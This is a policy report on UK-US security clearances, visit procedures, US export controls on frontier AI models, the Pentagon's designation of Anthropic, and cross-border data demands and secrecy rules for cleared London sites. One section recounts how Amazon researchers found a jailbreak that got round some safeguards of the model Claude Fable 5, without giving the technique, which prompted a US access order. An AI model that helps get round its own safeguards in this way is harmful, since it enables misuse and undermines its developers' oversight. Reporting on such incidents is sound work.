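Only SC and Developed Vetting (DV), not a Counter-Terrorist Check, are recognised for access to another country's classified information. Under the UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021), officials will consider vetting British nationals for American contracts, but will consider foreign nationals only for NATO contracts, and only if they have lived in the UK for five consecutive years.

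A French researcher in London could hold SC clearance for a British project and still be unable to use it for an American one. The US would usually have to give written approval before the researcher could see American SECRET material. Someone with dual British and French nationality could normally see it without that approval, as long as there was no conflict of loyalty. At TOP SECRET, access is likely to be limited to people whose only nationality is British or American. These rules could exclude a large part of a London lab's research team from this work.

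### The visit procedure in each direction

Most people who use a clearance in the other country do so through a request for visit. The International Visits Control Office (IVCO), part of the Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC), handles these requests for British defence contractors. Its American counterpart is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which also oversees cleared companies.

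A London employee going to a classified meeting in the US fills in the form with the site, subject and dates. The lab's security officer confirms the clearance and sends the form to IVCO, which forwards it through the British embassy in Washington. For visits from the US to the UK, the American company's security officer sends the form to DCSA, which certifies the visitor's clearance and passes the request to the British authorities.

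| | From London to a US site | From the US to a cleared UK site |
|---|---|---|
| Official lead time | At least 30 working days in the US system, or 35 from submission to IVCO | 20 working days at IVCO, plus 5 for DCSA |
| Government contact | A US defence contact, or else an export licence or similar approval | A contact in the Ministry of Defence or the armed forces |
| Longest approval | One year | Three years for a one-time visit, one year for recurring visits |
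| Short notice | 14 days, with later requests accepted only for critical missions | 10 working days at IVCO, for a visit of up to 30 days |

These lead times come from the Ministry of Defence, except for the extra five days, which are in DCSA's *Outgoing International Visits*. If there are no public holidays, they amount to seven weeks for the Londoner and five for the American. DCSA's *FAQs — International Operations* gives American hosts a figure of only 21 working days for incoming visitors, but a London lab should plan on 35 working days because its request has to go through IVCO and the embassy. It should also avoid visits around New Year, when the US Defense Department handles only the most urgent ones.

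The government contact in the table affects how much the visitor can see. If a US government or military body sponsors the visit, its approval includes instructions on what the hosts may disclose, and the hosts need no separate export licence. Without a US sponsor, the visit can still go ahead, but the host company needs an export licence or similar approval for the information it plans to discuss. If the US refuses the request, the visitor can still come but can discuss only public information.

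None of this applies to ordinary business trips. A researcher who flies to San Francisco to discuss an unclassified model with colleagues does not need a visit request. The two countries let security officers deal directly with each other to arrange short visits involving information up to OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE.

### What the US rules mean for a London office

A London office cannot get a US facility clearance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires the company to exist under US law and be located in the United States or its territories. The company also needs a sponsor, as in Britain. Its security officer and the official in charge of insider threats must be US citizens with clearances.

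The US government assesses a parent company and its subsidiary separately, so if Anthropic's American company had a clearance, the clearance would not cover Anthropic Limited in London.

US rules also make it hard for foreigners to do classified work inside a US company. Only US citizens can hold a US security clearance. In rare cases the government can give a foreigner a Limited Access Authorization, which allows access to particular classified information at Secret or below. The person must have unusual skills that a specific contract urgently needs, and there must be no suitable US citizen readily available who has a clearance or could get one.

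A cleared American company must also tell the US government about its foreign business. It must state on the SF 328, the standard form on foreign interests, whether it owns 10% or more of any foreign business, which would include a wholly owned London subsidiary. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, a cleared site must report negotiations and contracts that fall outside the usual US government channels if they may involve giving American secrets to a foreign interest or receiving foreign secrets.

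Suppose the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) offered a SECRET contract to OpenAI's British subsidiary. If OpenAI's American parent had a clearance and joined the talks, it would probably have to report them. If the subsidiary negotiated alone, the duty to report would be less clear, and the parent would be wise to ask DCSA before anyone in California saw British material.

### What is public about the labs' American clearances

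US rules forbid companies from using their facility clearances in advertising, so most of the evidence is indirect. It is strongest for Anthropic and OpenAI.

ASIS International reported that in July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200m and also made awards to OpenAI, Google and xAI. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Anthropic advertised a job managing employees' clearances and adding people to classified contracts. The job covers ordinary classified material and sensitive compartmented information, a category with extra restrictions that mainly protects intelligence.

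OpenAI said in early 2026 that employees with US clearances would work with government staff on its Pentagon contract, according to Bloomberg Government. It has also been hiring sales staff with top secret clearance, according to The American Prospect.

A contractor's employees normally cannot see classified information until their company has a facility clearance, so both groups very probably include a company that has one. This is not certain, because a US agency can also give individuals access outside the contractor system. Google's Pentagon agreement does not show which Google company holds a clearance, or whether anyone at Google DeepMind has one.

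In March 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the company would challenge this in court. The designation is separate from a facility clearance. But the US government can end a clearance that a company no longer needs, so a lab that loses its classified contracts could eventually lose its clearance too.

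### A Londoner joins a classified project in San Francisco

Suppose a British researcher in a lab's London office holds SC clearance for Dstl's radar project. The lab's American company has a Secret contract to help the US military recognise drones from sensor recordings, and wants the researcher to work on it.

A two-week visit is possible. The researcher's security officer sends the request to IVCO seven weeks ahead and names a US defence contact. The approval covers only the site and subject on the form, so if the team also has a classified project on missiles, the researcher cannot sit in on it. The hosts will know what they may disclose, but US rules forbid them to tell a foreign visitor where the limits are, so the researcher may not know why a colleague avoids a topic.

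The plan stalls when the lab offers the researcher a permanent job on the project. American companies cannot use visit approvals to employ foreigners who need export-controlled information, and the SC does not convert into a US clearance. The lab would have to apply for a Limited Access Authorization:

1. The lab gets written permission to disclose the information to a British citizen, or an export licence from the State Department.
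2. A senior official responsible for the contract endorses the application.
3. The lab sends DCSA the application with proof of citizenship, the permission or licence and, if available, a certificate of the researcher's UK clearance. It also needs an approved plan for controlling what the researcher can see.
4. If DCSA approves the application, the researcher fills in the standard American vetting questionnaire. The investigation is the kind used for Top Secret, although the authorization stops at Secret.

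The second step may be the hardest. The official would have to accept that the project urgently needed this particular person and that no suitable American was readily available. That would be difficult to argue in San Francisco, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of AI researchers.

Even if the application succeeded, the authorization would end with the project and would exclude intelligence information, so the researcher could not use it to see an intelligence agency's report on the drones. The researcher also could not take the job back to London, because US rules prohibit contractors from posting non-citizens abroad on programmes that involve classified access.

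The lab could instead move part of the work to London. The American company would need an export authorization before it negotiated a classified subcontract with the British one. It would then ask DCSA to check with the British government that the London site had an FSC. The US could send its recordings to the British government for delivery to the cleared room, where an SC would allow the researcher to use them. This would avoid the Limited Access Authorization, but the lab would need a cleared building as well as a cleared person.

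### An American with a US clearance moves to London

Suppose an American engineer with a final Top Secret clearance moves from the lab's San Francisco office to King's Cross for two years. The engineer wants to continue a classified American project and also help with Dstl's radar model.

Storage rules are the obstacle to the American project. US rules allow a contractor's employee to see classified information abroad for a specified contract, but the material must be kept somewhere the US government controls, such as an embassy or military base. The employee may not store it at the company's foreign subsidiary. DCSA answers "No" to companies that ask whether they can have a cleared overseas office with storage.

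An FSC for the King's Cross office would not remove this restriction. The office could hold American secrets that the US had formally transferred to the British government, but not papers that the engineer had brought from San Francisco. The engineer could work at the US embassy in south London and, with permission, take documents out during the day and return them at night. This might be enough for someone who writes reports, but it would be little help to someone who needs hundreds of AI chips, which an embassy is unlikely to have.

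The British project is easier to join, as long as the engineer still works for the American company. The company submits a visit request at least 25 working days ahead and names a contact at the Ministry of Defence. British officials decide whether the visit is justified and what the engineer can see. A one-time approval can last three years, so a single request might cover the whole posting. Dstl could still withhold some recordings from foreigners, whatever clearance they held.

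Moving the engineer to the British subsidiary's payroll would probably rule out this route, because DCSA accepts visit requests only from a cleared American company for its own employees. The engineer would then need a UK clearance, which a new arrival would struggle to get because it usually requires a period of UK residence. Staying on the American payroll would also simplify the return home, because the company could generally restore the engineer's access to US secrets without a new investigation.

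### Why neither clearance covers the weights

The lab could let the Londoner work on its most valuable unreleased model during the seven-week wait to see the drone recordings. The American engineer could sign in from King's Cross and, if the lab's permissions allowed it, open that model's weights, but could not keep any Secret documents in the office safe.

The American system, like the British one, exists to protect government information. Its rules define classified information as information that the government has formally designated as needing protection for national security. A broader category, controlled unclassified information, excludes anything a company holds in its own systems that did not come from the government or from work for it. A commercial model trained with the lab's own money normally falls outside both categories. But a version that the lab fine-tuned on the drone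 recordings might well be Secret.

US export controls can restrict access to unclassified technology by nationality, and a clearance does not exempt anyone from them. A cleared American site that employs foreign nationals normally needs a plan to keep them from accessing export-controlled information. If the US government brought a model's weights under those controls, the plan would have to cover the weights too.

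Otherwise the lab decides who can open the weights, and it cannot use either country's clearances to screen staff who have no classified work.

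## When US orders bar London staff from their own company's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two newest models. The order made no exception for people who had passed British security vetting. It lasted 18 days and its legal basis is still in dispute, but the department could issue a similar order to any of the three labs.

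### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), President Trump had signed an executive order a week before the release that let developers volunteer their most advanced models for government vetting before releasing them.

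Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government heard about it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an administration official as saying that the government asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then sent the company a letter, which arrived at 5:21pm Washington time on a Friday (10:21pm in London). From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreigner in the United States.

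Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationalities as they signed in, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that former White House AI chief David Sacks claimed the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety. Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

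Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had found only a few minor software flaws, all already known. It later tested eight other models on the one working attack in Amazon's report, and all eight, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce it. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

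Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a stake in the result. But it named the models, so others can repeat the tests, whereas the government has not published its evidence. Anthropic has the stronger case about this jailbreak, based on the public evidence. It is harder to judge from outside whether Anthropic should have paused the release while officials investigated.

The order ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to allow Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, roughly 100 companies and federal agencies according to Quartz (2026). The exemption covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained under the order while Anthropic trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Lutnick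 confirmed this (Bove, 2026). Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

### How access becomes an export

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs, cover much more than goods in shipping containers. Four kinds of transfer matter to a London office:

- An export sends technology out of the United States. An engineer in San Francisco who sends model weights to King's Cross exports them to Britain.
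- A deemed export releases technology to a foreign person inside the United States. If a British researcher opens the weights while visiting San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to Britain.
- A deemed re-export releases technology in one foreign country to a citizen of another, such as a French researcher at King's Cross.
- An in-country transfer passes technology to a new user within the same foreign country.

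Lutnick's letter covered all four, judging by the wording that News Times (2026) and other outlets published. US citizens and permanent residents (green card holders) do not count as foreign persons.

Companies can usually check a published list to see whether they need a licence. But BIS can also write privately to one company and impose a requirement that applies at once, with no public consultation. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and BIS had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

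According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, which do not include Britain. Neither power had previously been the basis for a ban on all foreigners.

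Nobody had much chance to raise the order's effect on allies. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

The main weakness in the government's case is that customers never receive the model, but send it a question over the internet and get an answer back. Since 2009, BIS had advised that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, as long as they could not download it or obtain its code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued over the order on 23 June, but the controls were lifted a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

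Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the likely reply that foreigners could use a model's answers to imitate it through distillation. But BIS does not treat handing over a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from the program to its source code. It would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly.

This argument helps customers much more than London researchers. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review both accept that the weights are probably controlled technology. Even if a court ruled that chatting to the model was not an export, a researcher who opens the weight files or runs code on the machines that hold them could still lose access. These researchers have the weakest legal protection, although they are the staff a lab would most want to keep working during a security scare.

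### Controls on weights after the diffusion rule

The United States briefly had a published control on model weights. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of certain advanced, unpublished models to the control list under the code 4E091. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, but Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains that BIS at that point only told its officials not to enforce it.

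The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed 4E091 from the list on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rest of the rule is about chips, and in particular about Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule narrows the old advice on remote access without overturning it.

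At present, no entry on the published list specifically stops a lab from letting its London staff open a model's weights. This makes daily work easier but leaves labs exposed to another letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control in its temporary category for new technologies, once the agency has worked out which model abilities concern it. A lab would then at least know before training a model whether British colleagues would need a licence to work on it.

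### What the order meant for Anthropic's London office

Neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department has published an account of what happened in London. From the Monday morning, any staff there who were not American citizens or permanent residents should have had no access to either model, though they could still work on older models.

They lost 10 working days on Mythos 5 and 12 on Fable 5. Losing Mythos 5 probably mattered more, because the two share an underlying model and a researcher with Mythos 5 could presumably do most of what needed doing on Fable 5. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Anthropic did not disclose whether anyone working on the new filter was foreign or in London.

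The company has since mostly changed how it deals with Washington. It promised to give the US government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to set aside computing power for joint research. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how dangerous a jailbreak is, so that a minor one doesn't set off another shutdown. OpenAI was never under a similar order, but at the government's request it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

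This should make a repeat of the June quarrel less likely. But none of the three labs appears to have announced a plan to keep its foreign staff working if there is another order. Closer ties with Washington can also hurt Britain, as the September request to keep new models from British testers showed.

### A London team under the order

Suppose a lab has 12 people in London who study how its newest model works. Six of them have Security Check (SC) clearance for Dstl's radar project. The lab then receives a letter with the same wording as Anthropic's.

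| Team members | UK clearance | Foreign person? | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five British citizens | SC | Yes | None, in London or San Francisco |
| One French citizen | SC | Yes | None, in London or San Francisco |
| One Indian citizen | None | Yes | None, in London or San Francisco |
| Three American citizens | None | No | Allowed in San Francisco, unclear in London |
| One citizen of both Britain and the US | None | No | Allowed in San Francisco, unclear in London |
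| One Canadian with a US green card | None | No | Allowed in San Francisco, unclear in London |

All six people whom the British government has vetted lose access, and the only five who might keep it have had no government checks. Even Developed Vetting would not have changed any of these outcomes, because Lutnick's letter based its restrictions on citizenship and residence. The lab could not rely on the UK-US agreement on clearances either, because the model is not classified.

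It is unclear whether the order covers the five others, because accounts of it differ. Anthropic described a ban on foreign nationals, which would let an American in London keep using the model. Axios described a ban that also covered any location outside the United States. If connecting to the model from King's Cross counts as sending it abroad, the user's nationality makes no difference. Because criminal penalties are possible, a cautious lawyer would cut off the whole office and ask Commerce on Monday. The five could then fly to San Francisco and use the model there, but their British, French and Indian colleagues could not, because any access there would be a deemed export.

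Sorting the staff would be easier than sorting millions of customers, because an employer has already seen its staff's right-to-work documents. Finding every route to the model would take longer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that foreign employees can reach a restricted model indirectly, through internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to it. At an AI lab, those might include the coding assistant, the search tool and many of the scripts in the testing system. The lab would also need to decide whether an American could paste the model's answers into a document that the London team reads. If the answers count as technology, as Rozenshtein thinks some might, sharing them in this way could also be an export.

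British equality law treats nationality as part of race, so a London employer that removed people's access because of their passports might also face discrimination claims from them. Steptoe, another law firm, said global companies might have to sort staff "by citizenship rather than role". Switching the model off for the entire London office would reduce the risk of such claims, but it would disrupt five more people's work.

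The harm to Dstl depends on which model its project uses. The six cleared researchers could carry on if they were fine-tuning an older model. If they needed the new one, their work would stop even though they and their room were cleared, and the lab might not be free to explain why, since BIS sends such letters in confidence.

### The Pentagon's supply chain designation

The Defense Department's decisions, like the Commerce Department's, can affect a British sponsor. In March 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricts the US military's use of Claude and stops defence contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon.

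The dispute began in contract talks, where Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on two separate legal grounds, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

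On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department had enough grounds to see a national security risk in continuing to use Claude in its systems. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the panel delayed the effect of its decision and that Anthropic was considering a further appeal. A sponsor should check the status of the case again before signing anything.

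The designation does not bind the Ministry of Defence, which could still hire Anthropic, but it could deter the ministry's suppliers from using Claude. Many large British defence suppliers also work for the Pentagon, often on the same aircraft, submarines or sensors. If one of them used Claude in software for a UK radar project and later wanted to use that software in a version the Pentagon was paying for, it would have to remove Claude from that version. To avoid maintaining two versions, it might choose another lab's model from the start. Palantir would face the same choice.

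*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade body CCIA, argues that the judgment will affect companies other than Anthropic, because it widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. CCIA represents large technology companies, which have an interest in a narrow reading. Still, British officials who choose a lab partly for its ethical limits on military work should bear in mind that a disagreement over terms of use led to a finding of national security risk.

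### Licences, exemptions and agreements

Lutnick's letter itself provided for licences. After an order arrived, the lab could apply for one to cover its London staff, and it could save time by keeping a current list of their nationalities, jobs and UK clearances. But Anthropic got its exemption for foreign employees only after two weeks of almost daily talks that involved a cabinet secretary. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the licence terms.

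Future orders would work better if they exempted the developer's own employees from the start. Washington might agree, because it apparently did not see staff as the main danger. It gave Anthropic's foreign staff access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, four days before it let the public use the safer one.

An exemption for all British users would work only if it also bound the officials who can impose licence requirements on individual companies by letter. In 2024 the Commerce Department dropped most of its licence requirements for exports to Britain and Australia as part of the AUKUS defence partnership. This made no difference in June, because a letter to one company can impose a requirement that the general rules do not.

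The November rule on chips contains a more useful exemption. It requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, but exempts companies whose ultimate parent is based in the United States, subject to reporting. The same exemption in a rule on models would apply to the British companies of all three labs. Their American ownership, which makes it harder to get a UK site clearance, would be an advantage in this one situation.

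US orders could also give some weight to UK clearances. American arms export rules already let an approved foreign company share controlled technical data with employees from third countries if the company's own government has cleared those employees. A similar clause for AI models would have let the six SC holders keep working, but it would not have helped their colleagues without clearances.

Britain could try to write some of this into an agreement with the United States. Unlike the 2025 technology memorandum, it might commit the US to giving advance notice of any order that affects a cleared British site, and to continuing access for vetted staff on government contracts. The US would almost certainly keep a right to override these commitments for national security, so the agreement's main value might be a few days' warning.

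Britain would have some arguments on its side. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, contends that the June order should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. If so, Washington would lose little by exempting them. The think tank CSIS points out in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls encourage foreign customers to look for other suppliers. Some American critics want a better process for their own reasons. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls for a standard way to evaluate dangerous models and for remedies proportionate to the problem.

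A sponsor with a contract to sign cannot wait for any of this, but it can reduce the risk by choosing where the model runs. If Dstl's project used a copy of the model in a locked room in London, the lab could not switch it off from California. American rules apply to American technology abroad, so a new order might still stop the lab from giving the copy to a new team member. People already using the copy would probably be in a stronger position than if they were connecting to an American server, but the contract should require legal advice on this point before the copy leaves the United States.

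The contract should also name a second model. One with published weights, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, would be a sensible choice because the regulations generally do not apply to software that is already freely available. It would be less capable than the lab's best model, but Dstl could measure the difference by running its radar recordings through both before it needs the second model.

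## Conflicting UK and US demands for data and secrecy

Storing data in London does little to protect it from US demands if the lab's American parent can access it. British demands raise a different problem because the recipient often has to keep them secret. Under the rules for cleared sites, the lab must also withhold some information from its parent that the parent's security staff, auditors and lawyers may need.

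### What American law can reach in London

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 to let US authorities demand data that a provider stores abroad. The provider must produce whatever is in its "possession, custody, or control", but *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) points out that the Act does not define those words. American courts differ in how they apply this test. According to Global Data Review (2019), a company can meet it by having either a legal right to the data or the practical ability to get it, so one company in a group may have to produce another's files.

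A US warrant might require OpenAI to hand over a British customer's conversations stored on a London server. If an engineer in San Francisco could open them with an ordinary administrator's account, the parent company would have the practical ability to hand them over. If nobody in San Francisco could log in, a court might still decide that the parent had control because it could order its subsidiary to send the files. heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* describes a legal opinion that reaches a similar conclusion about data held through German subsidiaries.

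The US CLOUD Act covers companies that carry or store other people's data, such as email, social media and cloud storage providers, according to CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*. A lab whose chatbot stores users' conversations is probably covered. Model weights and research notes belong to the lab, so prosecutors would more likely seek them with an ordinary subpoena or search warrant.

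A British department cannot rely on a central analysis of the risk. In *Digital Service Providers*, a written answer from March, the minister told Parliament that the technology department had made no central assessment of what the Act meant for UK government data (Murray, 2026).

US agencies can also obtain data through foreign intelligence orders. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets them collect the communications of foreigners abroad, such as British researchers in London, through American providers without a court order for each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

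Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that directives already issued to providers stay binding until they expire, and that a provider risks contempt if it defies a court order to comply. The surveillance court reportedly approved a one-year programme in March, and the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can run until 17 March 2027.

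Supporters want to restore the law through the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, notes that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform it. The best-known proposed reform would require agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications, but it would not protect researchers in London who are not American. If Congress lets the authority run out, agencies will generally need an individual order based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Most AI researchers would not meet that test, though a British official might.

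These powers are hardest to apply to a cleared room with no outside connection. The parent company could not log in, but an American court might still order it to have its subsidiary produce the files. The subsidiary's staff could commit a crime in Britain by handing over SECRET files, but if the parent did not produce them, it could be held in contempt in the United States. The US government could avoid this conflict by asking the Ministry of Defence for the material under the two countries' 1961 security agreement.

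### What British law can demand

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, British police and intelligence agencies can obtain a particular person's communications with a targeted interception warrant. *The U.K.-U.S. Data Access Agreement* (Deedman and Propp, 2025) explains that the warrant covers both stored and live messages. Prosecutors can rarely use material obtained this way in a British trial, so investigators who need evidence from an American provider can apply for an overseas production order under a 2019 Act.

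A technical capability notice requires a company to keep the ability to comply with warrants, which can include removing encryption that the company applied. To obtain data, the government still needs a warrant for each target, and Computer Weekly reports that a notice does not allow bulk surveillance. Notices typically go to large providers that expect many warrants, and Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* says that recipients are not allowed to reveal them.

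No public record shows that any of the three labs has received one, but the secrecy rule makes this weak evidence that none has. A popular chatbot with many British users would be a more likely target than a research office. The Home Office might want the lab to be able to supply a named user's conversations in readable form. If a lab later offered a service for which only customers held the encryption keys, it might have to change the service or withdraw it from Britain.

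### What the Data Access Agreement settles

Before October 2022, US law stopped American providers from giving the content of communications directly to British investigators, who had to ask the US government for help and often waited many months. The UK-US Data Access Agreement, signed in 2019, removed that restriction for investigations of serious crime. The Home Office's Investigatory Powers Unit sends the British requests and the US Justice Department's Office of International Affairs sends the American ones, according to The Record's *United Kingdom given right to directly request data from American companies*.

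Britain made 20,104 requests in the first two years, or about 27 a day. Fewer than 1% were for evidence to use in court. The agreement bars Britain from targeting Americans or anyone on US territory.

The agreement removes legal barriers to disclosure but does not force a company to hand over data. Covington's *U.S. and U.K. Sign CLOUD Act Agreement* (2019) explains that any compulsion must come from the requesting country's own law, and that the agreement gives neither country new jurisdiction over providers. The agreement would not give a lab permission to release Dstl's SECRET recordings, which are government secrets rather than a customer's stored messages. It also does not affect foreign intelligence collection under FISA.

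Agreements made under the CLOUD Act may neither require providers to be able to decrypt data nor prevent them from decrypting it, so they do not settle arguments about encryption. The US Justice Department told Congress that any duty to decrypt came from British law alone.

The agreement was still operating in June 2025, when members of Congress from both parties wanted the US government to review or renegotiate it. Neither government has publicly announced a suspension since then. Deedman and Propp point out that either side can stop applying it to one category of legal demand, so the US could limit its use without ending it.

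### The Apple precedent

Apple's Advanced Data Protection creates and keeps encryption keys on users' own devices, so Apple cannot open the files those users store in iCloud, even when it receives a lawful request. In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that Britain had ordered Apple to keep the ability to access any iCloud user's data, anywhere in the world. Apple withdrew the feature from British customers, but people elsewhere kept it.

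The US government objected strongly. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, ordered a legal review, and President Trump compared the demand to something you hear about with China. In August 2025, Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October, the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September, this time aimed at British users. It also reported that, according to senior British figures, the US was no longer pressing them to withdraw it.

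American pressure therefore seems to have narrowed the demand without ending it. The US government cared most about Americans' data, so it might object less to a British demand that affected only a lab's British customers. A notice that covered the lab's users worldwide would probably cause the same dispute.

The Home Office also tried to keep the whole case secret. In April 2025 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal refused to hide who the parties were or what the case concerned (Singh and Johnson, 2025). The tribunal later dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026.

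On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed publicly that Apple had received a notice. *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026) reports that the judges inferred that the government had authorised officials to brief the press, and found that anyone with a passing interest already knew about the notice. The judges have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the main hearing will be in the first half of 2027. The government says the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies.

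The judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) quotes a letter in which two members of Congress say that Apple had to ask the British government for permission to discuss the dispute in more detail with American officials. Britain let Apple brief the vice president, the attorney general and their staff, but not go into further detail with Congress. An AI lab under a similar notice could be unable to answer questions from the American politicians who oversee it.

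### What a cleared site cannot tell its parent

The existence of a Facility Security Clearance (FSC) is classed as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. The Ministry of Defence lets a supplier reveal it only to British government personnel and other FSC suppliers, to avoid drawing attention to what the site holds. Advertisements and publicity may not mention it.

The published policy contains no exception for parent companies, so read literally, it would stop DeepMind from telling Alphabet that its London site was cleared. The system can hardly work that way, because a parent has to approve the building work and may have to appoint British directors. A lab should therefore ask the Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC) to agree in writing who at the parent may know.

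The rule for the secrets themselves is stricter. The supplier may share material it receives or produces under the contract only with people who have a suitable clearance, a need to know and authorisation to work on the contract. Owning the supplier meets none of these conditions, so Alphabet's chief executive would have no right to see Dstl's radar recordings.

The parent may still have good reasons to ask questions:

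- **Auditors** want proof that the contract income is real. They could usually work from the payments and a statement by a cleared British colleague, without seeing the project files.
- **Security monitoring** often collects logs from every office in one place. Logs from a cleared room could reveal file names, working patterns and who has a clearance.
- **Lawyers** might want each employee's nationality and UK clearance on file for an American export licence, but sending that list to Washington could reveal that the site is cleared.
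- **Investors** may be entitled to hear about a serious breach. Under US securities rules adopted in 2023, a listed company must generally disclose a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

Only the US attorney general can delay such a disclosure on national security grounds, so British officials who wanted a delay would have to persuade the US government. A theft from one small room would rarely matter enough to Alphabet's investors to require disclosure, but a theft of Gemini's weights might. Anthropic would face the same rules after its planned share sale.

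### A breach in the radar room

In the earlier example, a lab fine-tunes a model on Dstl's SECRET radar recordings in a locked London room. One Tuesday at 8am, the Facility Security Controller finds that someone used a researcher's account at 11pm the night before, while the researcher was at home, to copy the model's adapter onto a portable drive. Meanwhile, the company's security team in California has seen the researcher's ordinary office account log in from an unfamiliar foreign address. The team suspects a connection and asks London for the room's logs, a copy of the disk and a description of the project.

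The London team should not send any of these without Dstl's approval, because all three could contain classified information. The department that owns the secrets also leads the investigation into their loss. The California team can still immediately lock the account, save the evidence and look for other victims on the company's ordinary network.

| Order | Who | What they can hear |
|---|---|---|
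| 1 | The Board Level Contact and cleared responders in London | What they need to secure the room and preserve evidence |
| 2 | Dstl and the ministry's reporting point for defence companies | An immediate report, followed by a full account of the damage |
| 3 | The site's ISAC adviser and, where appropriate, the police | The facts they need for their own work |
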